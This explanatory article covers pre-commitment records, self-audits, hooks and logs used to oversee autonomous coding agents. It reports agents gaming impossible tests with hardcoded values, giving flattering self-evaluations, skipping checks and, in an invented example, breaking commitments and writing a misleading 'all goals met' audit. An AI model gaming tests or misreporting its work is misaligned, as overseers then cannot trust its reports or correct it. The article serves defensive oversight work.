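# Pre-commitment records and self-audits for monitoring autonomous coding agents

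## What records does a coding agent leave, and who reads them?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Some developers require the agent to write two documents besides the code. Before it acts, it writes a pre-commitment record of its plan, the costs it expects, and its promises. When the work ends, it writes a self-audit comparing what it did with what it committed to. Developers have assembled this practice from their own tools, features of the software that runs the agents, and research on how well language models report on their own work.

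Pre-commitment records and self-audits are one answer to a fast-growing supervision problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. A developer who hands a task to an agent often does something else while it runs, and then has to judge what happened from written traces.

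### The loop and the harness

To document the mechanism, Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built Ark, a small open-source agent whose central loop is only 18 lines of code. Suppose a developer requests a fix to a bug in how a program reads dates. The software sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), the developer's request, and a list of tools the model may call. The model returns a request to read a particular file. The software reads the file, adds its contents to a running history, and sends the history back to the model. The model then returns a request to edit the code, and later one to run the tests. The software adds each result to the history. The loop stops when the model returns a final message with no tool call.

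Engineers call the software around the model the harness. The model only produces text; the harness finds the tool calls in that text and either carries them out or refuses to. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a comparison of five harnesses, describes components that ask the user to confirm certain calls, confine commands to an isolated environment, or run hooks, small programs that run at fixed moments such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. In Ark, the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a line to the system prompt forbidding this. A harness can enforce the same rule, rather than rely on the model to follow it, by checking its history for the read and rejecting the change if it finds none.

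The history grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the history nears the limit, the harness compresses it, commonly by asking the model for a summary, and then sends the summary instead. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in Codex, Claude Code and several other agents. The full transcript can stay in storage, but the model no longer works from it. Going back to it each time would be slow and expensive. For a session with 800,000 tokens of history, the paper puts the cost of one fresh summary at $13 and the time at about 26 minutes.

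Compression loses information. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list. The answers after compaction were close to random guesses. A ten-line plan is much more likely to survive than a list that long. But late in a long session, an agent may still be working from a paraphrase of its original plan, or from no plan at all, and its output may not show this.

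More is lost between sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent, after which it keeps only what it or the harness wrote to storage. Valente explains that the model itself retains nothing from one call to the next and seems continuous only because the harness resends the history. Ark holds its history in working memory and never saves it to disk, so each run starts empty. Larger harnesses work around this. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a system prompt that the harness builds at start-up partly from "memory", meaning notes stored in earlier sessions. If an agent ends its work with a promise about next time, that promise can therefore affect the next session only if it is saved in a file that the session loads.

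### Plan, action log and report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that a session can leave. The plan is what the agent says it will do, either in prose or through a task-list tool that some harnesses provide. The action log is the harness's list of tool calls, each with its target. The report is the agent's last message to the user, describing what it did and how it turned out.

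In the date example, the plan might be to find the parsing function, correct it and run the tests. The log would contain a search, two file reads, three edits, a failed test run, another edit and a passing test run. In its report, the agent might write two sentences stating that the bug is fixed and the tests pass.

The agent writes the plan and the report, but the harness writes the log. It adds an entry whenever it runs a tool call, whatever the agent writes about that call before or afterwards, so the log can be used to check both the plan and the report. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Codex and Qwen Code append log entries to a text file, OpenCode uses a database, and Gemini CLI writes files through a dedicated recording service.

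The log records the agent's actions but not its reasons, so a reader can see that the agent deleted a test but not why. An agent that does not write the log might still be able to damage it. If the log is stored on the machine where the agent runs commands, its safety depends on file permissions or on a copy kept elsewhere.

### SWE-chat

Much of the evidence about these records comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real sessions. The sessions come from open-source developers who had installed a tool made by the company Entire. Once a developer switches it on, the tool saves the transcript of each agent session in the project's repository, links it to a commit (a saved set of changes to the code), and works out which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories containing these transcripts,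 download them, and remove personal details and passwords.

The collection was first released in April 2026. By September it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Sessions averaged roughly 110 tool calls each, which partly explains why few people read logs from end to end.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 68.8% of the sessions in SWE-chat, down from 85% in the April release. Harnesses differ in whether they offer a task list or a separate planning mode, so SWE-chat's findings about "agents" are largely about one product. About 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own repository. The developers are early adopters who agreed to make their sessions public, and company code is missing. When a user discards everything the agent produced, the transcript never reaches the repository, so Baumann and colleagues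 expect their success rates to be too high.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release of 5,851 sessions, 82.9% of them from Claude Code. They recovered both a plan and a log from only 2,646 sessions, fewer than half. The true share may be somewhat higher, since they used a language model to find the plans and it missed a stated intention in 9 of the 50 passages they checked by hand. In 535 sessions the agent left both a task list and a plan in prose, but the two overlapped little, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think this is because agents typically write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose later, once they have read some code and are thinking a few steps ahead. When a session has both, anyone checking the agent's work against its plan must choose which one to use.

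### What developers read

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the fullest description of how people supervise agents, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Before the agent started, the developers set limits on what it could touch, broke tasks into small pieces, and challenged its plans. They rarely watched it run, but they reviewed the result afterwards. Review was the most discussed part of the job, and many had settled on shortcuts for it. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's explanations and closing summary of changes for anything that looked wrong. When the code was in a language or library they did not know, they tended to trust the agent.

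One participant said "I just look at the plan" and that he did not care what happened in between. Another read and approved every line because colleagues would question him about it in meetings. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may well have been enough. The interviews are also more than a year old, and agents now run for longer.

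*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports on four software engineers who used an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated hard at first, while writing the request and reading the agent's proposed approach. While the agent worked, text scrolled past faster than they cared to follow, and two looked around the room. At the end they checked that the Excel file was correct but mostly did not review the code. None could say afterwards how many functions the script contained. Four people doing one low-stakes exercise are weak evidence, and an engineer with a real system to maintain might have read more. But their behavior within this single task, paying close attention to the plan and then glancing at the outcome, matches the pattern in the interviews.

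Behaviour on a larger scale also suggests that people read plans and object to them. Baumann and colleagues looked at the last tool call before a user interrupted an agent. In 14.7% of those cases, it was the call with which the agent leaves planning mode to start work, although that call makes up only 0.1% of all calls.

Few developers read agents' logs. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, conducted in August and September 2026, 56% said they inspected changes to the code, while 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions. That answer covers both keeping and examining logs, so the share who examine them may be lower. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action, such as running a command or using the internet,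 without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. These figures are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to be representative. They are also somewhat at odds with the interviews, since 57% of survey respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Longer tasks might explain the difference, or people may claim to be more vigilant than they are.

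The obvious reason for the shortcuts is the volume of code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Giving people the log does not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) call it a critical challenge to make traces of an agent's steps informative without overwhelming the reader. In their user studies, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise them, participants found basic traces cumbersome to check against, and an interface built for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

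Some developers have other agents do the reading. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they delegated reviewing to other agents more than any other part of supervision, and used hooks to run some checks automatically. A person may then see only what a second agent reports about the first agent's work.

Developers therefore rely heavily on the report. It is short, written in plain language, and arrives when they have to decide whether to accept the work. But it can omit or misstate much of what the agent did.

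### Checkpoints, promises and audits

Developers do not want to be asked about everything. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Wu and colleagues found that preferences vary with past experience of agents. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted it to stop when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

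In the supervision of agents, a checkpoint is a point at which the agent must produce a written record before it may continue or finish. In programming, the word also commonly means a saved state of the files that a developer can restore after a bad edit. Entire uses it for a saved session record linked to a commit. SWE-chat contains more than 54,000 checkpoints in Entire's sense, none of which required an agent to write anything.

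At the opening checkpoint, the agent writes the pre-commitment record, which covers the plan, the scope of the work, the evidence that will count as success, any predicted tradeoffs and any promises. A predicted tradeoff is a drawback or side effect that the agent expects and accepts, stated specifically enough that it can later turn out true or false. For the date bug, "importing files will take up to 10% longer" qualifies, but "there may be some performance impact" is too vague. A promise is a statement that the agent will or will not do something in the current session or a later one, such as "I will leave the database alone."

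The agent writes the self-audit at the closing checkpoint. Like the ordinary closing summary, it is a self-report, but the agent can no longer choose its topics and must state what became of each commitment. In the date example, the log shows whether the agent ran the tests or edited the database files. The 10% prediction is harder to check. If no command in the log timed an import, the agent has no measurement to compare with the prediction, and an accurate audit marks it as unresolved.

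## What is the agent asked to write before it acts?

Pre-commitment records have no standard format. The eight fields below come from several tools and courses, none of which includes all eight. Each field allows a later check if the entry is specific enough to turn out wrong.

Consider a request from UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, the slides for a lecture in Emmett Witchel's course on coding agents at the University of Texas. A command-line program crashes when someone runs a search with nothing in it. The agent should make empty searches "print no results and return 0" (the code a program returns when it finishes without an error), leave other searches as they are, and ask before changing how people call the program. Possible entries for this task, good and bad, are:

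| Field | Good entry | Bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as understood | An empty search prints the words "no results" and returns 0. At present it crashes. | Improve search. |
| Files and systems in scope | `app/cli.py` and `tests/test_cli.py`. No network access. | The relevant files. |
| Planned steps | Reproduce the crash, write a failing test, edit the query parser, run all the tests. | Investigate and fix the issue. |
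| Alternatives rejected, and why | Catching every error in the main function, because that would hide unrelated crashes. | Other approaches were less suitable. |
| Predicted tradeoffs | Scripts that rely on the error code to detect an empty search will stop detecting it. | Some compatibility risk. |
| Actions ruled out | I will not edit existing tests or install packages. | I will be careful with the tests. |
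| Conditions for stopping to ask | If the fix needs a new command-line option, I will stop and ask. | I will ask if anything is unclear. |
| Evidence that will decide success | A new test with an empty search fails before the edit and passes after it. The existing tests still pass. | I will make sure it works. |

The user can check the goal against what they meant before any work starts. "Print no results" could mean printing the words "no results" or printing nothing, and the good entry makes clear which meaning the agent has chosen.

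A reviewer can check the scope entry mechanically. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, can list every file the agent altered, and any listed file missing from the record is out of scope. The reviewer can also compare the planned steps with the order of calls in the action log. A missing step is not necessarily a fault, because the agent may have learned something from the code that changed its plan. UT Austin's *Final project guide* has a sensible rule for such changes. Students may change a project's scope, but they must record the reason and what will now count as success.

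Rejected alternatives help a reviewer spot a reversal. If the agent rejected catching every error in the main function but the finished code does exactly that, either its original objection was wrong or it gave up on a better fix, and the user will want to know which. The reviewer can check the predicted tradeoff by running a script that relies on the error code. For ruled-out actions and stopping conditions, the reviewer checks the log for forbidden edits and for points where the agent should have paused but did not. The evidence entry names the tests that someone will run at the end.

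Software alone can do some of this checking, such as comparing lists of files or searching for a forbidden command. Judging the goal and the rejected alternatives requires a reader who understands the task.

### Evidence named before the code exists

Witchel's course at UT Austin, *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), requires students to use Codex and Claude Code, and emphasizes the evidence field. The slides for the 27 August lecture separate two decisions that students tend to merge. Before any edits, the student decides whether this is the right change by reading the approach, the files it will touch and the tradeoffs it accepts. Before accepting the work, the student decides whether the change did its job by reading the diff (the lines added and removed) and the evidence. The student must name that evidence at the first decision, "before you have a diff to like." Otherwise, according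 to the slides, people accept the result because they liked the plan.

The rule is for the student, not the agent. An agent can propose the evidence in its record, but if it also has the final say, it can choose a test that is easy to pass. So a person needs to approve this entry before the work starts.

The *Final project guide* also says that a test should reject a plausible wrong version of the program. In the search example, a wrong version might print "no results" for every search. A test that only tries an empty search would pass this version, so the evidence must also include an ordinary search. UT Austin also cautions that tests that repeat the code's assumptions are not independent proof, however many there are.

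Anthropic's *give claude a feedback loop* applies the same idea to bug fixes. The agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, runs it, and confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The developer has the test committed to the repository before asking for the fix, and a hook prevents the agent from editing it. Anthropic calls such a test proof that the bug is gone, which is a little strong because the test covers only the inputs someone thought to include, but the agent can no longer pass by changing the test.

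It also helps if the agent must run something to produce the evidence. The Texas slides cite an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Its stock agent would write a solution, reread its own code, decide that it looked right, and stop. LangChain made several changes to the harness at once, including a required verification pass before the agent could finish. With the same model, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. According to the slides, the largest single contributor was the rule that the agent run checks rather than just reread its code.

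### Short records at decision points

When an agent writes its opening record, it cannot foresee every choice it will face. *PACT* (the Programmatic Agent Constraint Toolkit), a free add-on that a solo developer wrote for Claude Code and similar agents, requires shorter records at particular moments, called "required checkpoints". Before continuing past each one, the agent must show the user a labelled block of text.

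Version 0.10.0 describes eight types of checkpoint. When a user reports a bug, the agent must trace the chain from symptom to cause and open a bug file before writing a fix. When weighing two or more approaches, it must compare them side by side and name its sources. Before calling an outside package, it must cite where it checked how the package works, rather than guess from memory. Before editing a file that other files depend on, it must trace those dependencies three steps in both directions. The other checkpoints apply when the agent builds part of a user interface, decides whether to pass work to a cheaper model, completes a stage of a long job, or declares the task done.

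Several of these produce one field of the full record when the agent has the most information about it. An agent comparing two approaches halfway through a task can give better reasons for rejecting one than it could before reading the code. The disadvantage is that the agent must recognise when an entry is needed. If it does not notice that it is choosing between approaches, it will not write the comparison.

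*PACT* rates its checkpoints as "hard to skip" and its hooks as impossible to skip. The instructions only demand a checkpoint, whereas a hook blocks the call. The developer also claims that the checkpoints are immune to "cognitive load", meaning that agents still write them when a task gets complicated, but reports no measurements. It is therefore unclear how often agents write the checkpoints and whether writing them improves the work.

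### A reason for every command

The Epistemic Agent requires a record before every command. Monperrus introduced it on 4 September 2026 in *coding-agent*, a series of posts on his website. He then developed and tested the design with colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes that work.

An ordinary shell tool, which lets a model run commands on the computer, takes one argument: the command. The Epistemic Agent's shell tool also requires a type and a reason. The reason is free text. The type must come from a closed list of seven:

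| Type | What the agent declares it is doing | Should it change files? |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Looking around to understand the code | No |
| `test-hypothesis` | Running an experiment to confirm or refute a belief | No |
| `verify` | Re-running a known check on finished work | No |
| `setup` | Preparing the environment | Yes |
| `change-state` | Making a lasting change that is part of the result | Yes |
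| `revert` | Undoing an earlier change that proved wrong | Yes |
| `cleanup` | Removing temporary files that the agent created | Yes |

The type adds information that the command lacks. For example, an agent would run the test suite with the same command whether it was trying out a theory about a bug or confirming a finished fix.

The harness rejects any call that lacks a valid type or gives a reason shorter than 20 characters. Otherwise it runs the command, compares the project's files before and after, and checks the differences against the declared type. It then writes the declaration and the observed effects side by side in a journal, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

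Suppose an agent runs `sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py` and declares it as `test-hypothesis`. The command disables line 22 of a test file by turning it into a comment. A command declared as `test-hypothesis` should leave the files unchanged, but this one changed `test.py`, so the harness records a contradiction. The harness can also raise a warning from the command's text alone, because `sed -i` edits files in place. In a stricter mode, it refuses such a call before it runs. Checking the text is unreliable, though, because a command to delete a missing file changes nothing, and a Python script can rewrite files without containing any word that signals an edit.

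To see whether the journal exposes cheating, Bobadilla and colleagues used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by tampering with the tests or tailoring its code to the faulty ones, and the right response is to report the fault. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of those, the agent disclosed the cheating in its own stated reasons. In one case, it described putting in "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values" to pass the tests.

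The automatic comparison of types and effects found contradictions in only three runs, all of which the stated reasons had already exposed. This was mainly because the agents made most of their edits with dedicated file tools, for which the harness assigns the type itself, so there was no declaration to contradict. Two human raters found all 44 by reading the free-text reasons. This suggests that the reason field is worth keeping even though software cannot easily check it, at least while models are this candid. The experiment had no comparison group without required reasons, so it cannot show how much of the cheating a reader would have found in an ordinary transcript. The stated reasons also may not be the ones that actually drove the model.

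### From instructions to hooks

A model may ignore a system prompt that asks for a pre-commitment record, but a hook can make the record a condition of editing. Going by Anthropic's guide to hooks in Claude Code, it could work like this:

1. The developer registers a script in a settings file, to run before any call to the Edit or Write tool.
2. The model proposes an edit. Before carrying it out, the harness sends the script a description of the call, including the session's identifier, the tool's name and the proposed change.
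3. The script looks for the session's record on disk and checks that every field has an entry.
4. If the record is complete, the script exits with code 0, meaning that it has no objection. The harness goes on to its usual permission checks.
5. If anything is missing, the script exits with code 2 and prints a reason. The harness cancels the edit and passes the reason to the model, which can write the record and try again.

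The script needs an exception for the record itself, or the agent could never write it. The script also has to be reliable, because if it crashes, the edit normally goes ahead unless the developer has set failures to block. A hook that covers only Edit and Write misses files that the agent changes through shell commands. Anthropic advises developers who need to see every change to cover the shell tools too, but as the `sed` example shows, it is hard to tell in advance which commands will alter a file.

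Hooks can also keep the record in the agent's context. Claude Code can run a hook after each compaction to add text back to the context, which a developer could use to restore the original commitments word for word. But hooks can also weaken oversight. One example in Anthropic's guide automatically approves every plan the agent presents, so the agent may start work on a plan no one has read.

A script of this kind is good at checking facts, but not at judging whether a plan is thoughtful. *StateMirror* (2026) describes one that checks, before a tool call runs, whether the conditions the call depends on hold in the environment. The check takes milliseconds, and 94% of the calls it flags are real errors. *PACT* proposes that a hook should block any violation that `grep`, a text-search program, can detect, and that anything requiring understanding should be left to the agent.

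The limits are clearest in *episteme*, an open-source tool unrelated to Bobadilla and colleagues' tool despite its name. It blocks high-impact actions, such as publishing a package or changing a database's structure, until the agent has saved a record with five fields: the core question, what it knows, what it does not know, what it is assuming, and what result would prove it wrong. Each entry must be at least 15 characters long, and the tool rejects placeholders such as "n/a" and "tbd". A vague entry such as "Something could go wrong", at 24 characters, meets the length requirement. The developer acknowledges that fluent but empty entries pass, and relies on comparing predictions with outcomes over time to catch them.

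Claude Code also offers hooks that call a language model instead of a script, and a developer could use one to grade the record. The model would reject an entry like "something could go wrong" more often than a character count would. But the grade would be another model's judgment, and the agent may learn from the feedback which wording passes.

### Checking what the agent has read

A gate can also check what the agent has done instead of what it writes. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, built for agents that edit code or submit a fix before they have examined enough of the program to justify the change.

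At the start of a task, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then lists conditions for what the agent should inspect before each kind of action. For example, the agent might have to inspect the functions that call a function before editing it. ECLoop then uses a map of the program to link each condition to particular functions or files, and discards any it cannot link. Some conditions can't be linked until the agent proposes an edit, because the edit shows which function's callers are relevant.

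ECLoop checks the conditions with fixed rules rather than a language model. It searches the agent's commands and their output and marks a condition as met when it finds the matching event, such as the relevant lines of code appearing on screen. The agent's statement that it has looked does not count. At every step, ECLoop adds the list of unmet conditions to the model's context.

The agent may read and search freely. When it proposes an edit or a submission *a* at step *t*, ECLoop works out the set

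$$U_t(a) = \{\varphi \in C_t : \varphi \text{ applies to } a \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is unmet}\}$$

where *C<sub>t</sub>* contains all the conditions that ECLoop can check by that step. If the set is empty, the action goes ahead. If not, ECLoop holds the action and tells the agent what is missing. It will do this up to three times for the same target. After that it lets the action through and records which conditions remained unmet.

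Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which pairs real GitHub issues with hidden tests. They used two models and two harnesses, the minimal research tool mini-swe-agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI, where ECLoop runs as a hook. Each baseline was the same model and harness without ECLoop, with one attempt per task.

| Harness and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Change in tokens | Change in cost |
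|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | −12.1% | −10.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | −6.2% | −6.1% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | −5.4% | −5.3% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | −1.4% | −1.5% |

The cost figures include writing the conditions. Xu and colleagues think the agents used fewer tokens overall because they spent less time following up edits they should not have made. The gate also caused some failures. With mini-swe-agent and GPT-5-mini, ECLoop solved 68 tasks that the baseline had failed, but failed 9 that the baseline had solved. Such failures occurred when the agent kept proposing the same action until ECLoop ran out of holds and let the action through.

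Xu and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its own patch and revises it up to three times. Results fell slightly, to 54.8% for GPT-5-mini and 74.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. They conclude that reviewing a patch afterwards cannot make up for decisions based on too little evidence. That is a broad conclusion from one method, and in Self-Refine the model had no earlier commitments to compare its patch with.

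Xu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini on 100 of the tasks. Full ECLoop solved 68. It solved 58 when they kept the guidance but removed its power to hold actions, and also 58 when they replaced the structured conditions with a prose summary. With only 100 tasks, the exact size of these drops is uncertain, but they suggest that telling an agent what to examine is less effective than refusing its edits until it has done so.

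In ECLoop, the same model writes the conditions and drives the agent, so the conditions may omit exactly the evidence that the agent overlooks. A vague bug report leads to poor conditions. Displaying a function on screen satisfies a condition even if the agent has not understood it. ECLoop's gains came from making agents read more code before acting, so they are not evidence that writing a plan would improve the code by a similar amount.

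## What does the agent do when the session ends?

To write its self-audit, the agent goes back to its pre-commitment record and accounts for every entry. Developers have published parts of this procedure in various tools and templates. Together they give seven steps:

1. Reload the original record from storage, unaltered.
2. Mark each commitment as kept, broken, changed or untested.
3. Attach to each mark a pointer to the log entry that shows it.
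4. List any actions that nobody planned.
5. Compare each predicted tradeoff with the result.
6. State the risks that remain.
7. Copy promises that are still open into a file that the next session will load.

At the end of the session, the agent has to reload the record because its context may hold only a paraphrase. The file must also still contain what the agent wrote at the start. AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, summarises a method from Anthropic in which an agent works through a saved list of features, each with a flag for whether its tests pass. Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format. A copy the agent has no permission to edit is safer still.

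Pointers save the reader from searching the whole log, but some commitments leave little trace in an ordinary log. The security company Trail of Bits (2026), in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, reports that Codex tended not to read an entire codebase even when explicitly told to. The company built a tool called aicov that tracks which lines Codex has read. An agent that promised to read everything could then point to that record.

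The evidence must also cover what the agent committed to do. In *Don't Ship Until Destruction Fails* (tysonchan.pages.dev), a developer describes a model that built a code-search tool and gave itself 13 passes out of 13. The model had checked line counts but had never run the tool in a real agent's workflow. When the developer asked whether it would use the tool instead of an established one, the model called its work a demo.

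The agent has to look for unplanned actions in the log, because the pre-commitment record doesn't include them. *Session-orchestrator session-end*, a set of closing instructions for agents, calls them "emergent work" and requires the agent to document them. The record's limit also applies to audits by a second agent, which cover only what the developer's rules explicitly state, as maxicontieri notes in *AI Coding Tip 024*. A complete list of actions would be as long as the log, so the agent should leave out routine reading and searching and list the changes it made outside the planned scope.

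OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* includes a useful example of how to report remaining risks. In it, an agent tries to reproduce a finance paper about using neural networks to hedge investments. The agent labels one of the paper's claims a "close approximate reproduction" and lists the remaining uncertainty on a separate line: the original training data, random seeds and saved models were unavailable. A reader can see how strong the result is and what would make it stronger.

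When a session ends, the agent needs to record any unfulfilled commitments outside it. *Session-orchestrator session-end* has the agent create a "[Carryover]" entry in the project's issue tracker that lists what it has done, what is left and any context the next session will need. gzkit's *Agent Session Handoff Obligations* requires a written handoff whenever a session ends with incomplete work.

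### The "untested" label

Suppose an agent predicted that a page would load within a second, but never timed it. If the only labels were "kept" and "broken", the agent would have to guess, probably in its own favour. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Marking the prediction "broken" would also be wrong, since it would send a developer looking for a fault that may not exist. The label "untested" shows the developer that the page still needs to be timed.

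The World Wide Web Consortium's *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, a shared format for test results intended mainly for website accessibility, makes a similar distinction. It has five outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. "Untested" means that nobody ran the test, while "cannot tell" means that it is unclear whether the subject passed. If a page loads in 0.9 seconds on one run and 1.2 on the next, the agent has tested it but cannot tell whether it passed. With only four labels, the agent can mark this result "untested" too, as long as it adds the two measurements.

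Some tools for coding agents check the work against its plan or requirements. Kurrent's *Errors & plan validation* describes a command that extracts the plan from a session, compares each item with what happened, and marks it as completed, pending or unverified. In Forward Future's *Codex completion contract loop*, the agent fills in a table that matches each requirement to its evidence. The work cannot count as complete while the evidence for any required item is weak, missing or contradicted.

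That rule also discourages agents from using "untested" as an excuse. Without it, an agent could avoid measuring anything likely to give a disappointing result, then truthfully mark half its record "untested". Requiring a reason also helps. For items the agent never started, *Session-orchestrator session-end* has the agent state whether the work was blocked, dropped out of scope, or not reached in time.

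### Dated additions to the record

Plans often change for good reasons, but an agent should not edit the record to match. Suppose it predicts that builds will take up to 10% longer, measures 25%, and changes the prediction to 30%. The self-audit will then show an accurate prediction. If the agent adds a dated entry instead, the 10% stays, and the new figure appears below it with the time and the reason. The reader can see that the agent wrote the second figure after the measurement, so it was not a prediction. The harness should supply the time, since an agent could enter a false one.

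In *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a template for long Codex tasks, OpenAI recommends revising the plan itself. The agent keeps this "living document" up to date so that a new agent could continue the work from that file alone. The template preserves some history by requiring timestamped progress entries, a dated log of decisions and their reasons, and a note explaining each revision. At the end, the agent compares the result with the original purpose. But if the agent has rewritten a prediction, the reader must search older versions of the file to find the first one. An agent can keep both a living plan, which is better for continuing the work, and a fixed record, which is better for auditing it.

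Other fields already use fixed records. Software teams write architecture decision records, short documents that explain a design choice. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, on Martin Fowler's website, a team should never change a record after accepting it, but should write a new one that supersedes it and link the two. US rules on electronic records, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), require a computer-generated, time-stamped trail of changes and forbid changes that obscure earlier entries.

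The closest parallel is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration* explains that researchers can never alter a registered study plan. If they change their minds before they have access to the data, they can submit a new version with its own timestamp, and the old one stays available. When they submit the finished paper, they report any deviations from the plan.

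Recording a plan in advance does not guarantee that anyone will disclose departures from it. *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* (Association for Psychological Science) cites a study of 23 preregistered papers. All but two deviated from their plans, and only one fully disclosed every deviation. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton argue that preregistration can still be valuable when researchers deviate, provided they document the changes well. An agent's record has the same weakness, because it may go unread unless someone or something compares it with the work.

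The "changed" label also needs a limit, because an agent that could release itself from a commitment by adding a note would never have to mark one "broken". For commitments that protect the user, such as leaving the database alone, "changed" should require a reference to the user's approval.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A developer asks an agent to speed up a search endpoint, the part of a web service that answers search requests. Before it starts, the agent writes these entries in its record:

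> Prediction: 95% of requests will finish within 300 ms.
>
> Prediction: Memory use will grow by under 200 MB.
>
> Commitment: I will not change the database schema.
>
> Commitment: I will run the integration tests.
>
> Promise: Next session, I will remove the temporary flag that switches on the new code.

The schema is the definition of how the database organises its data. Integration tests check that several parts of a program work together, while unit tests check small pieces separately. The log contains 80 entries, four of which matter here:

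| Log entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Edit `search/cache.py` | Adds a store of recent results, switched on by a temporary flag |
| 58 | Edit `db/schema.sql` | Adds an index to speed up lookups by title |
| 73 | Run the unit tests | All pass |
| 80 | Run a load test | 95% of requests finish within 260 ms; memory use grows by 340 MB |

The agent then writes a flattering audit:

> All goals met, tests pass.

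A developer who had asked only for a faster search might accept this. The endpoint is faster, and the tests that the agent ran did pass. The problems appear when the developer compares each line of the record with the log:

| Entry in the record | What the flattering audit offers | What the log shows | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of requests within 300 ms | "All goals met" | 260 ms (entry 80) | Prediction correct, with 40 ms to spare |
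| Memory growth under 200 MB | "All goals met" | 340 MB (entry 80) | Prediction wrong, 140 MB over the limit |
| No schema change | "All goals met" | Edit to `db/schema.sql` (entry 58) | Broken |
| Run the integration tests | "Tests pass" | Unit tests only (entry 73) | Broken |
| Remove the flag next session | Nothing | Flag added (entry 41) and still there | Open; carry forward |

Both "broken" and "untested" apply to the missing integration tests. The agent committed to running them and did not, so the commitment is broken. Whether search still works with the rest of the service is untested. No single log entry can prove that something did not happen, so the agent should cite entry 73 and state that it is the only test run in the log apart from the load test.

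The agent might object that an index is not a schema change because it adds no tables or columns, and some developers would agree. The commitment "I will not edit `db/schema.sql`" would have avoided this argument, and Git could have checked it. If the agent had stopped before entry 58 and obtained permission, it could have marked the commitment "changed" and cited the approval. The edit also belongs in the list of unplanned actions, since none of the entries mentions an index.

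The agent predicted that memory use would stay below 200 MB but did not promise it, so the extra 140 MB is a forecasting error rather than a broken commitment. It could still be the most serious item in the table if the service runs on small machines.

The agent had said it would not add the index, but it did so before the load test, so some of the gain in speed may come from the index. If the developer removes the index, the 260 ms figure will no longer apply and someone must repeat the test. In a good audit, the agent would list this dependency under remaining risks, along with the untested connections to the rest of the service, and copy the promise about the flag into the next session's notes.

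### Audits and checklists in use

Codex has a similar audit built in. A developer types `/goal` followed by an outcome, such as getting 95% of checkout requests below 120 ms while the correctness tests still pass. Codex then keeps working across turns. Before it marks the goal complete, it must compare the objective with concrete evidence, including changed files, test results and benchmark output. In OpenAI's example, an improvement from 180 ms to 135 ms is not enough because it misses the 120 ms target. Codex also cannot declare success if it runs out of budget or cannot run the benchmark.

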